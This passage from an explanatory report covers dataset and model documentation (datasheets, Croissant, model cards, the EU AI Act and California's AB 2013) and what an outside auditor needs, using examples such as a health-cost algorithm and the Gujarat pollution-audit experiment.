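Several other formats appeared around the same time as the datasheet. Bender and Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for collections of text and speech. These add detail about the people behind the data, including the annotators who labelled it. An annotator's native language or social background can affect, for example, whether they label a sentence as rude. The Dataset Nutrition Label, also from 2018, presents a dataset's problems in short modules for quick reading. Data Cards (2022) are organised around what specific readers need to know for a given purpose. Google had earlier released a large collection of images with a simple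 data card, which Gebru and colleagues describe as a lightweight datasheet.

People have to read all of these, which is slow for an auditor with a thousand datasets. Croissant, a format introduced in 2024, puts the record into a file with fixed field names that software can read. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 fields in version 1.1. Ten are basic, such as name, creator and licence. The other 20 belong to the responsible-AI extension and include how the creators collected and labelled the data, how they handled missing values, and what limitations they know of.

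A program can use such records to find every dataset whose creators left the missing-data field empty, or to list what changed between two versions. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, which host datasets, all support the Croissant format. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has required Croissant records for submitted datasets since 2025 and the responsible-AI fields since 2026. In a survey after the 2025 round, 16% of authors reported difficulties with submission, mostly in hosting their data or generating the Croissant file.

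A hosting site can fill in some fields automatically by inspecting the data. For the loan file, it could supply the column names and the file format, but a person would have to explain the labels and the exclusions. Software can confirm that the labelling field has been filled in, but not that the entry is true.

AI models can help write these records. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems that draft a Croissant record from the paper describing a dataset. The best one made a single pass through the paper with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the longer responsible-AI fields were still unreliable. Gebru and colleagues had opposed automating datasheets because writing the answers makes creators think about what they are doing. A more basic limit for an auditor is that even a good model can't extract a labelling rule that nobody wrote down.

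### How good the records are

Most public datasets have no useful record. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) studied 7,433 dataset cards, the descriptive pages that accompany datasets on Hugging Face. *SIEVE* (Mbodji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 30.9% of the site's dataset repositories had a non-empty card. These repositories accounted for 95% of downloads, so people mostly use datasets with some documentation. But even among the most popular datasets, the section on biases, limitations and effects averaged only about 2.1% of the card's content.

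That study measured how much creators had written, which doesn't show whether it was correct. Checking that takes far more work, because someone has to trace each claim to its origin. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning researchers, did this for the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that popular hosting sites omitted licences more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%.

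For *CroissantMiner*, Arda and colleagues examined 602 papers describing datasets, mostly ones with many downloads on Hugging Face. An AI model drafted a 30-field record from each paper. Twenty-two volunteers then compared 102 of the drafts with the papers, giving every field at least three ratings. Nobody checked the other 500 drafts. On average, the papers documented 19.2 of the 30 fields.

More than 90% of papers described the dataset's uses and its limitations, but fewer than 25% gave the period of collection, explained what data was missing, or said how the creators had filled in missing values. Authors can write about limitations without records, but they can only supply these other details if someone kept notes. The neglected details are also among those an auditor needs most. In the loan example, a description of the missing data would have led an auditor straight to the 12,000 excluded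 applicants.

The volunteers also found the answers on labelling and cleaning hard to judge. Their agreement was 0.45 for the field on analysing annotations and 0.46 for the field on preprocessing, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If trained readers disagree about whether a summary matches a paper, an auditor relying on the same prose may misread it too.

These figures probably overstate the quality of dataset records in general, because popular datasets with a published paper are likely to be better documented than most. But Arda and colleagues counted only information in the paper itself, not on a separate dataset card, so the figures also understate how well those datasets are documented. None of these studies covered private files like the vendor's.

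Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, argue that datasheets describe data without measuring its quality, so filling them in better would not solve the problem. Two careful readers of the same datasheet could still disagree about whether the data is good. They propose DataRubrics, a scoring guide with ten dimensions, including the source of the data, the annotators and quality checks. They scored 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS datasets track by hand, and used AI models to score papers from other conferences. They also reviewed recent dataset papers and found that reporting on annotators' backgrounds was sparse and inconsistent.

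A common scale would help conference reviewers compare submissions, but it is less useful to an auditor because a dataset's quality depends on its purpose. The vendor's file might rate well as a record of past lending and still be a poor basis for scoring people who have never borrowed. Winata and colleagues accept that a resource has to be judged by its intended purpose, and say the rubric should guide expert judgement without replacing it.

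In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) reviewed the literature and found that practitioners seldom use the existing documentation standards, and that one important reason is the work involved. The job often falls to people who are not machine-learning specialists. The work mostly benefits people other than those who do it, which is a fairly good argument for making records compulsory.

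### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the six-page template that providers fill in. The European Commission published the template in July 2025. Its first section covers the provider, the model and the broad types of data. The second covers sources, with separate headings for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else. The third covers how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

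Under the act, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". For scraped websites, the 2025 template calls for listing the top 10% of domain names by volume of content, with a lower threshold for small companies. Such a list would probably include a newspaper's site but not a small blog. Nobody could use the summary to reconstruct the training data or run the tests in the datasheet table.

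The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

Compliance during the year without enforcement was poor. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They found only four documents labelled as summaries, all from smaller developers or open projects, and a similar file from Microsoft for its Phi-4 model. They scored these five documents for transparency and usefulness against 242 criteria, weighted by importance. Transparency meant that the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness meant that readers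 could obtain and understand it.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft's file replaced the template's question about the use of public data with a statement that the company follows all relevant laws on personal information. However, Microsoft had not labelled the file as its official summary.

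The scores show that a small team can fill in the form properly, which undermines any claim that it is too burdensome for a large company. The evaluators had only the documents, so they couldn't check whether the contents were true. One evaluator did the scoring and the other reviewed it with them, so their lack of disagreement is weak evidence that the scores are reliable. A company can also score highly because it has little to disclose. Bria, for example, trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires few details.

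According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that week that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one and then a fine. These powers let the Commission go beyond the public summary, which ordinary readers can't do.

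### California's AB 2013 and the argument over trade secrets

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content, to post a "high-level summary" of their training data before releasing a system to Californians. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and also covers systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics for the summary. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, any cleaning, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. Developers may give ranges and estimates for datasets that keep changing.

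That list overlaps considerably with a datasheet but requires much less detail. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular drawing may learn only a dataset's name and a range of dates to investigate. The law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. It also has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law to enforce it.

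OpenAI's disclosure groups its data into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, and gives a rough starting date of 2018. An outsider could test almost nothing in such a statement and show it to be false. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, complains that the disclosure doesn't tell copyright holders whether the company used their work. Readers also can't use it to compare how the data might affect different groups of people.

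The AI company xAI is challenging the law in court. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. It says even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal of that decision on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty remains in force.

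xAI's point about rivals has some force when it comes to the names of unusual sources, which may have taken a company years to find. It is much weaker for facts like the number of rows removed or the rule for labelling them. And it applies only to publication, since a company could still show an independent auditor the full record in confidence. Neither the EU's summary nor California's comes with such a check.

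Neither law would help the auditor of the loan tool, because the tool is not a general-purpose or generative model. The relevant EU duty is the AI Act's separate requirement for technical documentation on high-risk systems.

### Data that nobody has read

A datasheet works best when its author knows the data. The creators of a file of 50,000 loans could read a fair sample of it in a week. No one at a company that has downloaded billions of web pages has read more than a tiny fraction of them, and the company can't say how many describe a given group of people or whether their authors consented. *Datasheets for Datasets* recommends answering as many questions as possible and leaving the rest, and its example datasheet marks several answers as unknown. Marking an answer as unknown is better than guessing, but a datasheet made up mostly of unknowns gives an auditor little to check.

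The company knows what its own software did, so it can record the rules its crawler used to choose pages, the filters that removed some of them, and how much each filter removed. Orr points out that outsiders don't know how the leading companies' crawlers choose pages, and cites research showing that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. An auditor with a filter and a sample of raw pages could run the filter on the sample and see whose writing it removes.

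Orr wants companies to also explain why they made each choice, because existing records tend to make a messy process look tidy in hindsight. Reasons are harder to audit than rules because a company can invent a respectable motive later, so notes written at the time would be better evidence. If an engineer wrote that a filter removed too much African-American English and the company kept the filter, an auditor would learn more from that note than from a published summary.

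A company can also measure properties of data it can't read. Mbodji and colleagues propose certificates for datasets of computer code, each covering one property, such as whether the programs build without errors. A public random seed determines which items are sampled from a fixed version of the dataset, so the owner can't choose flattering examples. Volunteers run an agreed check on the sampled items, and anyone can repeat their work. In one illustration, 7 failures among 2,500 items are few enough to certify a failure rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence.

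This proposal answers the objection about self-serving records better than any questionnaire, at least for properties that a program can test with a yes or no, such as whether a link works. A program can't test in this way whether a passage demeans someone. The proposal is still a research plan, and its pilots have not yet been run.

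## Documenting the model and the decisions made with it

An auditor can learn from a dataset record what went into a model, but not how often the model is wrong or what a bank or hospital does with its output. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers report error rates in a model card, a record of one or two pages released with the model. No format for recording what organizations do with the output is as widely used.

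### The model card and results by group

A model card has nine sections, which cover basic details (such as the developer and version), the intended uses, the groups and conditions that might affect performance, the metrics, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Companies can keep some of this private. If the training data is proprietary, for example, Mitchell and colleagues ask only for a few basic facts about it, such as how it is split between groups.

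"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends that developers report results for each group separately and for combinations of groups. One reason it gives is a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so the figures for women and for Black employees looked acceptable even though Black women got neither kind of job.

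Developers also need to report each kind of error separately. A loan tool can reject someone who would have repaid, or accept someone who later defaults. Applicants care more about the first mistake and the bank about the second, so a single accuracy figure can hide a trade-off between them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting every type of error and explaining which ones the developer tried hardest to avoid. They wrote a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It was also more likely to miss a real smile among men overall.

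An auditor can try to reproduce each of these figures if the developer names the test data and makes it available. The card should also give each figure's uncertainty, because an error rate reported without the number of people tested can look much more certain than it is. If a test set contains only 40 women from group B and the model gets 4 of them wrong, the measured error rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 23%.

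The second sample card covers a Google-owned tool that scores online comments for toxicity. The testers put different identity words into the same template sentences and compared the scores. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. An auditor with black-box access could repeat this test, but would first have to know which version a website was using when it removed a particular comment.

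### What the card leaves out

Model cards have fields for the version and the decision threshold, but the threshold is the one the developer used in testing (0.5 for the smile detector), not the cut-off that a customer such as the bank later chooses. The card has no separate field for the prediction target, meaning the exact quantity the developer trained the model to predict, and no fields for staff overrides, appeals or logs of individual decisions. Most of these omissions follow from the card's purpose, since a developer can't describe decisions that a customer hasn't made yet.

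Human overrides of a model's decisions can change the result of an audit. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for a loan, and the tool passes 600 from group A and 500 from group B. Loan officers then overrule some of the rejections, approving another 60 people from group A and 20 from group B. The approval rates are now 66% and 52%. Group B's rate was 0.83 of group A's before the overrides and is 0.79 afterwards. A US rule of thumb for hiring treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so the overrides take the system below a threshold that the model alone met. The vendor's model card could describe the model accurately without revealing this.

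Two other formats cover more than a single model. IBM researchers proposed FactSheets in 2018, modelled on manufacturers' declarations that a product conforms to a standard. FactSheets add information on safety, security and where a model came from (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, *TechOps*, 2025). System cards, which Meta introduced in 2022, describe how several models and rules work together in a product. AI companies now also use the name for the reports they publish with new general-purpose models. These reports mostly describe capabilities and safety tests, and can run to hundreds of pages without covering how any particular bank or hospital uses the model.

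### A health score that predicted cost

A clear case of a fault that a model card would have missed comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial tool that helps choose patients for extra care, such as additional appointments and help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

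The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Because the records included diagnoses, laboratory results and costs as well as scores, the researchers could check whether patients with the same score were equally ill.

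At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory measurements, such as those for blood pressure and diabetes, showed the same pattern. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by giving places held by healthier white patients to sicker Black patients below the cut-off. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

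The tool didn't use race as an input, but its target was flawed. The developer had trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs over the coming year. Sicker people usually cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less. One reason is that they face more obstacles to getting care, so less is spent on treating them.

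The tool predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged about $35,500 for Black patients and $34,100 for white patients. Even a model card that carefully reported accuracy by race would therefore have been falsely reassuring, because both the predictions and the test would have used cost, which was the wrong quantity.

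Obermeyer and colleagues confirmed the cause by training three new models on the same data with different targets. When the target was total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group. Their share was 21.0% when the target was avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The developer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and also found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers and the developer worked together to try a target that combined cost with health, which reduced this disparity by 84%.

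A short file with the lines "Purpose: find the patients with the greatest health needs" and "Target: total medical costs next year" could have pointed an auditor to the problem. Reading them together, the auditor would ask whether cost tracks need equally well in every group, and could check by counting chronic conditions among Black and white patients with the same scores.

Documenting the target wouldn't have been enough, though. Predicting cost was standard practice in this industry, so many buyers knew the target or could have found out. But no one with the health data to test the difference had compared the target with the purpose. A documented target makes that comparison easier to think of, but the auditor still needs a measure of patients' needs that doesn't come from the model's target.

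### A minimum file for an outside assessor

The file in the table combines what a model card covers with the facts that only the deployer knows. For the loan tool, the vendor could supply the second, third and fourth items and help with the first. The bank would supply the rest.

| Item | What the file should contain | Test it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and target | What the system is for, what the model predicts, and why the one stands in for the other | Compare scores with a separate measure of the purpose, group by group |
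| Data | The dataset record, and a hash of the training file | Confirm that the record describes the data the developer used |
| Model version | An identifier, the dates of use and a list of changes | Match past decisions to the right version, and rerun old cases on it |
| Results | Errors by type and group, with counts and the test data | Recalculate the figures |
| Thresholds and rules | Every cut-off and exception, with its dates, its reason and the person who approved it | Apply the rules to recorded scores, and see whether the same decisions follow |
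| Human review | Who can overrule the model and on what grounds, with a record of each override | Compare overrides across groups and between members of staff |
| Notice and appeals | What affected people are told, how to appeal, and the number and outcome of appeals | Trace a sample of appeals, and look for faults that keep coming up |
| Decision log | For each case, the date, inputs, version, score, final decision and person responsible | Replay a sample, and check that no cases are missing |
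| Known faults | Complaints, incidents and attempted repairs | Test whether each repair worked |

The decision log matters most, because auditors need it to test thresholds, overrides and versions. It is also the one record that nobody can reconstruct later. A bank can interview its staff about last year's rules, but if it kept only the final decisions, the scores may be permanently lost.

The auditor needs to check the log, like the vendor's count of excluded applications, against a second source, such as the bank's record of rejection letters. If there are more letters than rejections in the log, the log is missing some cases. Because the log and the file contain personal and commercial information, the auditor would receive most of this material in confidence, and the public would get a shorter version.

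### The EU's technical documentation and logs

The EU's AI Act will make much of this file compulsory for high-risk systems. Under Article 11, the provider, usually the developer, must write the technical documentation before selling the system or putting it into use, and must then keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain (European Union, 2024).

The annex covers the system's purpose, design, data, testing, risk management, human oversight, later changes and the plan for monitoring it after release. Providers must state what they designed the system to optimise for, which is close to what mattered in the health case. They must also report its accuracy for the specific groups it is meant to be used on, and supply test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, which gives an investigator someone to question.

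The annex describes the product the provider sells, so it is weaker on the decisions the customer makes with it. The vendor of the loan tool must document how a person can oversee it, but doesn't have to report how often loan officers at one bank overrule the tool, or who wins on appeal.

Article 12 partly fills that gap. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the system operates. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months. For loans, six months is too short for an auditor to learn who defaulted, although a court might decide that an "appropriate" period is longer. The article lists what a log entry must contain only for some biometric systems, so a log could comply and still omit the officer's final decision.

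The public has no right to see the technical documentation. It goes to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that governments approve to assess conformity. For credit scoring, the provider assesses itself, so the file may go unread outside the company unless an authority requests it. The bank gets shorter instructions for use. An independent auditor has no right of access under Article 11 and would need the vendor's agreement to see the file.

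The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed who can use these files. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation through the authority that supervises the market, in accessible language and a machine-readable format. A company that supplies a model or component to the provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will give. Smaller companies may use a simplified documentation form, which notified bodies have to accept. The European Commission still has to produce this form, and its design will determine how much detail the documentation retains.

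The same amendments let companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias, which would help them calculate accuracy by group. But one condition is that no other party may access the data, which appears to prevent a company from sharing it with an outside auditor on this legal basis. The auditor might then see the error rates for each group but be unable to recalculate them.

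The omnibus also postponed the main duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists credit scoring and employment screening among the uses affected.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation and logs for standalone high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
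| The same for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| High-risk systems already in use on those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without such a change |
| Documentation of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 |

The third row leaves a large gap. If a vendor starts selling its loan tool in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, banks can use it for years with no Annex IV file. An auditor of such a tool will depend on whatever records the vendor and the bank chose to keep.

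### The form for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which the 2026 amendments did not delay. These duties follow the same timetable as the public summary of training content, and enforcement for older models starts in August 2027, as Hill explains in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

A company can meet the documentation duty by signing a voluntary code of practice and following the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, which comes with a Model Documentation Form. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the form covers a model's architecture and design, training methods, data sources and energy consumption. Companies must update the information when the model changes and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. The old versions would help an auditor investigating a decision from several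 years earlier.

Each item on the form has a label showing who it is for. Some items are for downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model. These companies can also ask for any further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits, and should normally get an answer within 14 days. Other items are for the Commission's AI Office or national authorities, which see them only on request. The AI Office must give the legal basis and purpose of each request, and may ask only for what is strictly necessary. Everyone who receives the information must protect trade secrets. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing any of it.

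The form's intended readers don't include independent auditors either. If the vendor built its loan tool on a general-purpose model, it could request information about the model's limits, but it might need permission to share the answers with an auditor. Companies that release a model under a free and open licence are mostly exempt from the form, unless the model is among the most capable, which the act classes as posing systemic risk.

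### TechOps templates and public registers

Annex IV lists what a file must contain but doesn't provide a convenient layout. *TechOps* provides three open-source templates designed to meet its requirements, one each for data, models and applications. An application's record refers to the records of the models it uses, and each model's record refers to those of its datasets. The data team can therefore describe the labels once, and the application team can concentrate on intended uses, limits and how people interact with the system.

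Lucaj and colleagues treat every version of a document as fixed. When something changes, the team writes a new version and keeps the old one, so an outsider can reconstruct the system's state on a particular day. This is more useful to an auditor than a web page that a company keeps overwriting. The researchers tried their templates on a dataset of skin tones, a model that finds human outlines in photographs, and a safety system for construction sites. They then revised the templates using feedback from developers, lawyers and managers at several companies. This is evidence that people can fill in the templates, but not that auditors find more faults with them.

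Some governments publish part of this information for their own systems. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a form with a short summary for ordinary readers and a longer section for specialists. The longer section covers the tool's owner and supplier, how staff use its output, the data and the main risks. It also covers how people review decisions and the route for appeals, which a model card leaves out.

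The UK government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, with exemptions for matters such as national security, but set no deadline or penalty. In November that year, The Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered an AI system since then. The government published a batch of records the following month. The mandate evidently had little effect until journalists began asking about it.

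The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, with voluntary registration at first. An entry can describe an algorithm's purpose, legal basis, data, technical operation and risks, and people's role in the decision. The legal basis is particularly useful to outsiders, who can compare what the law permits with what the agency describes.

Neither register contains the decision logs or test data needed to check an agency's account of its own system. The registers are mainly useful because people can learn from them that a system exists. A lawyer or journalist can then request the underlying records, and can look for missing entries by comparing the register with public contracts. A city that has bought fraud-detection software but registered nothing is a good place to start an audit.

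### How full the documents are

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), used data from October 2022, when Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models. It found cards for 32,111 of them, or 43%. Popular models were much more likely to have cards, and models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched each card for keywords associated with the standard sections.

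| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even these figures overstate how much the cards document, because a section can exist without containing much. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections discussed actual results, or about 4% of all cards. Those results tended to be averages over a whole test set, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues wanted. Software automatically generated most of the environmental sections.

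Liang and colleagues also tested whether better model cards attract users, and found weak evidence of a commercial reward for documentation. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. Weekly downloads rose by 29% in one batch of 16 models, while a comparison group showed no significant change. Downloads barely changed for the other 26, perhaps because of the Thanksgiving holiday.

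The contents of at least some cards had changed by late 2025. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports on 100 Hugging Face cards, of which more than 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 60% listed uses that the developer considered out of scope, and only about 20% covered how to interpret the model's behaviour. The sample is small and its categories differ from those of the earlier study, so the two studies don't measure a trend. In both studies, developers wrote more about how they built a model than about when people shouldn't use it.

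The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main survey of what the companies behind the best-known AI models disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues published its third edition in December 2025, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators. The indicators cover how a company built its main model, the model's properties, and how people use the model after release. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information.

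The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. The researchers changed the indicators and the list of companies after 2024, so some of the fall reflects a harder test and newly added companies. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, though IBM sells largely to other companies and may have more to gain from openness than a company with a popular chatbot.

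Like the count of dataset cards, all three studies measured disclosure, not accuracy, so a company could raise its score by writing more without making its system easier to check.

### When a written claim can be tested

Critics of documentation rules fear that companies will produce paperwork to satisfy a checklist while their systems stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues partly accepted this point in their original proposal for model cards, writing that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise the cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended third-party audits among several other safeguards.

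*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to compare an extended model card with five major AI and privacy policies, including the AI Act. The check takes less than two minutes and costs about $3. Twelve practitioners who tried the tool needed an average of 28 minutes to fill in the card. The tool's ratings of possible violations correlated with those of human experts at about 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

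This could help a small company notice that it has no appeals process. But, as with automatic checks of dataset records, the software can't verify that the description is true. Checks that are easy to repeat might even make the problem worse, because a company could keep rewriting its description until the warnings disappear.

An outsider can test a claim about a decision system if the claim refers to a particular version and period, includes something countable or measurable, and concerns records the outsider can obtain. A bank could write, for example, "From January to March 2026, using version 3.2 and a cut-off of 650, we approved 60% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B, and a loan officer reviewed every rejection within five days." An auditor can recalculate the approval rates from the bank's log, then check 200 of the rejections for a review. If 30 have none, the claim is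 false. If an officer recorded 300 reviews in 20 minutes, the claim is technically true, but the reviews were probably worthless because they took four seconds each.

Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, tried to rewrite ten model cards and ten datasheets as formal requirements, which engineers use to specify what a product must do. They judged that 83% of the sentences in an average model card contained relevant information. With the strictest of their three templates, in which every requirement must use the word "shall", they could express only 37% to 79% of that information, depending on the document.

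Much of what didn't fit the strict template concerned limits and doubts. For instance, one datasheet described its data as "believed to be more representative", and the template had no way to express that uncertainty. An auditor can't test a belief directly, but the sentence gives them a reason to measure how representative the data is. A file that left out everything untestable would lose leads like this one. Peng and colleagues had looked for high-quality examples, so ordinary documents would probably do worse. Even with a formal requirement, someone still has to obtain the evidence and run the test.

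A regulator can counter companies' preference for vague claims by rejecting vague answers and punishing false ones. The 2026 amendments allow fines for giving the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about the systems it supervises directly. The Office can also order a company to preserve its data and documents and explain its system, and it may appoint independent auditors to help. These powers cover only certain systems, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those within very large platforms and search engines. The vendor of a specialised loan tool would normally answer to a national authority instead.

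## Appointing the auditor, paying for the work and agreeing the terms

In most audit markets, the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. The company may not rehire an auditor who writes a negative report.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $20,000 a year from the vendor of the loan tool and expects to keep the work for five more years. If failing the tool brings a 50% chance of losing the client, an honest fail costs the auditor an expected $50,000. If a false pass has a 2% chance of being discovered, and would then cost $1 million in lost business, its expected cost is only $20,000. The honest fail becomes the better financial choice if the vendor can't take its business elsewhere, or if the chance of discovery rises above 5%.

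Few auditors would explicitly weigh their findings against future business, but the pressure to keep a client is visible in credit ratings. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. Some charge the companies they rate, while others charge investors. One study compared ratings of the same companies by an agency of each type and found a wider gap where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

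### The Gujarat experiment

That comparison comes from the review of earlier research in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The paper's own study is the best evidence on what happens when auditors' incentives change. It was a two-year randomised experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

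Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to file a yearly audit. A private firm visited each plant in the study for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

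The plants chose and paid their own auditors, and they shopped around. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a reformed system and left 240 in the ordinary one. Each plant in the reformed group had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned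 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants in the ordinary system without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' figures clustered suspiciously just under the limit.

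| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Smoke readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports by about 80%, but auditors in the reformed group still reported too many readings just under the limit. Some firms worked in both groups at once, and these firms reported more pollution under the reformed rules than under the ordinary ones. The improvement therefore can't come only from better firms joining the reformed system.

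About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator mainly punished extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was over the limit by a factor of less than 1.5, but in more than 70% of cases where it exceeded ten times the limit.

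The result for pollution is less certain than the one for honesty. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was only borderline statistically significant. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a record of violations.

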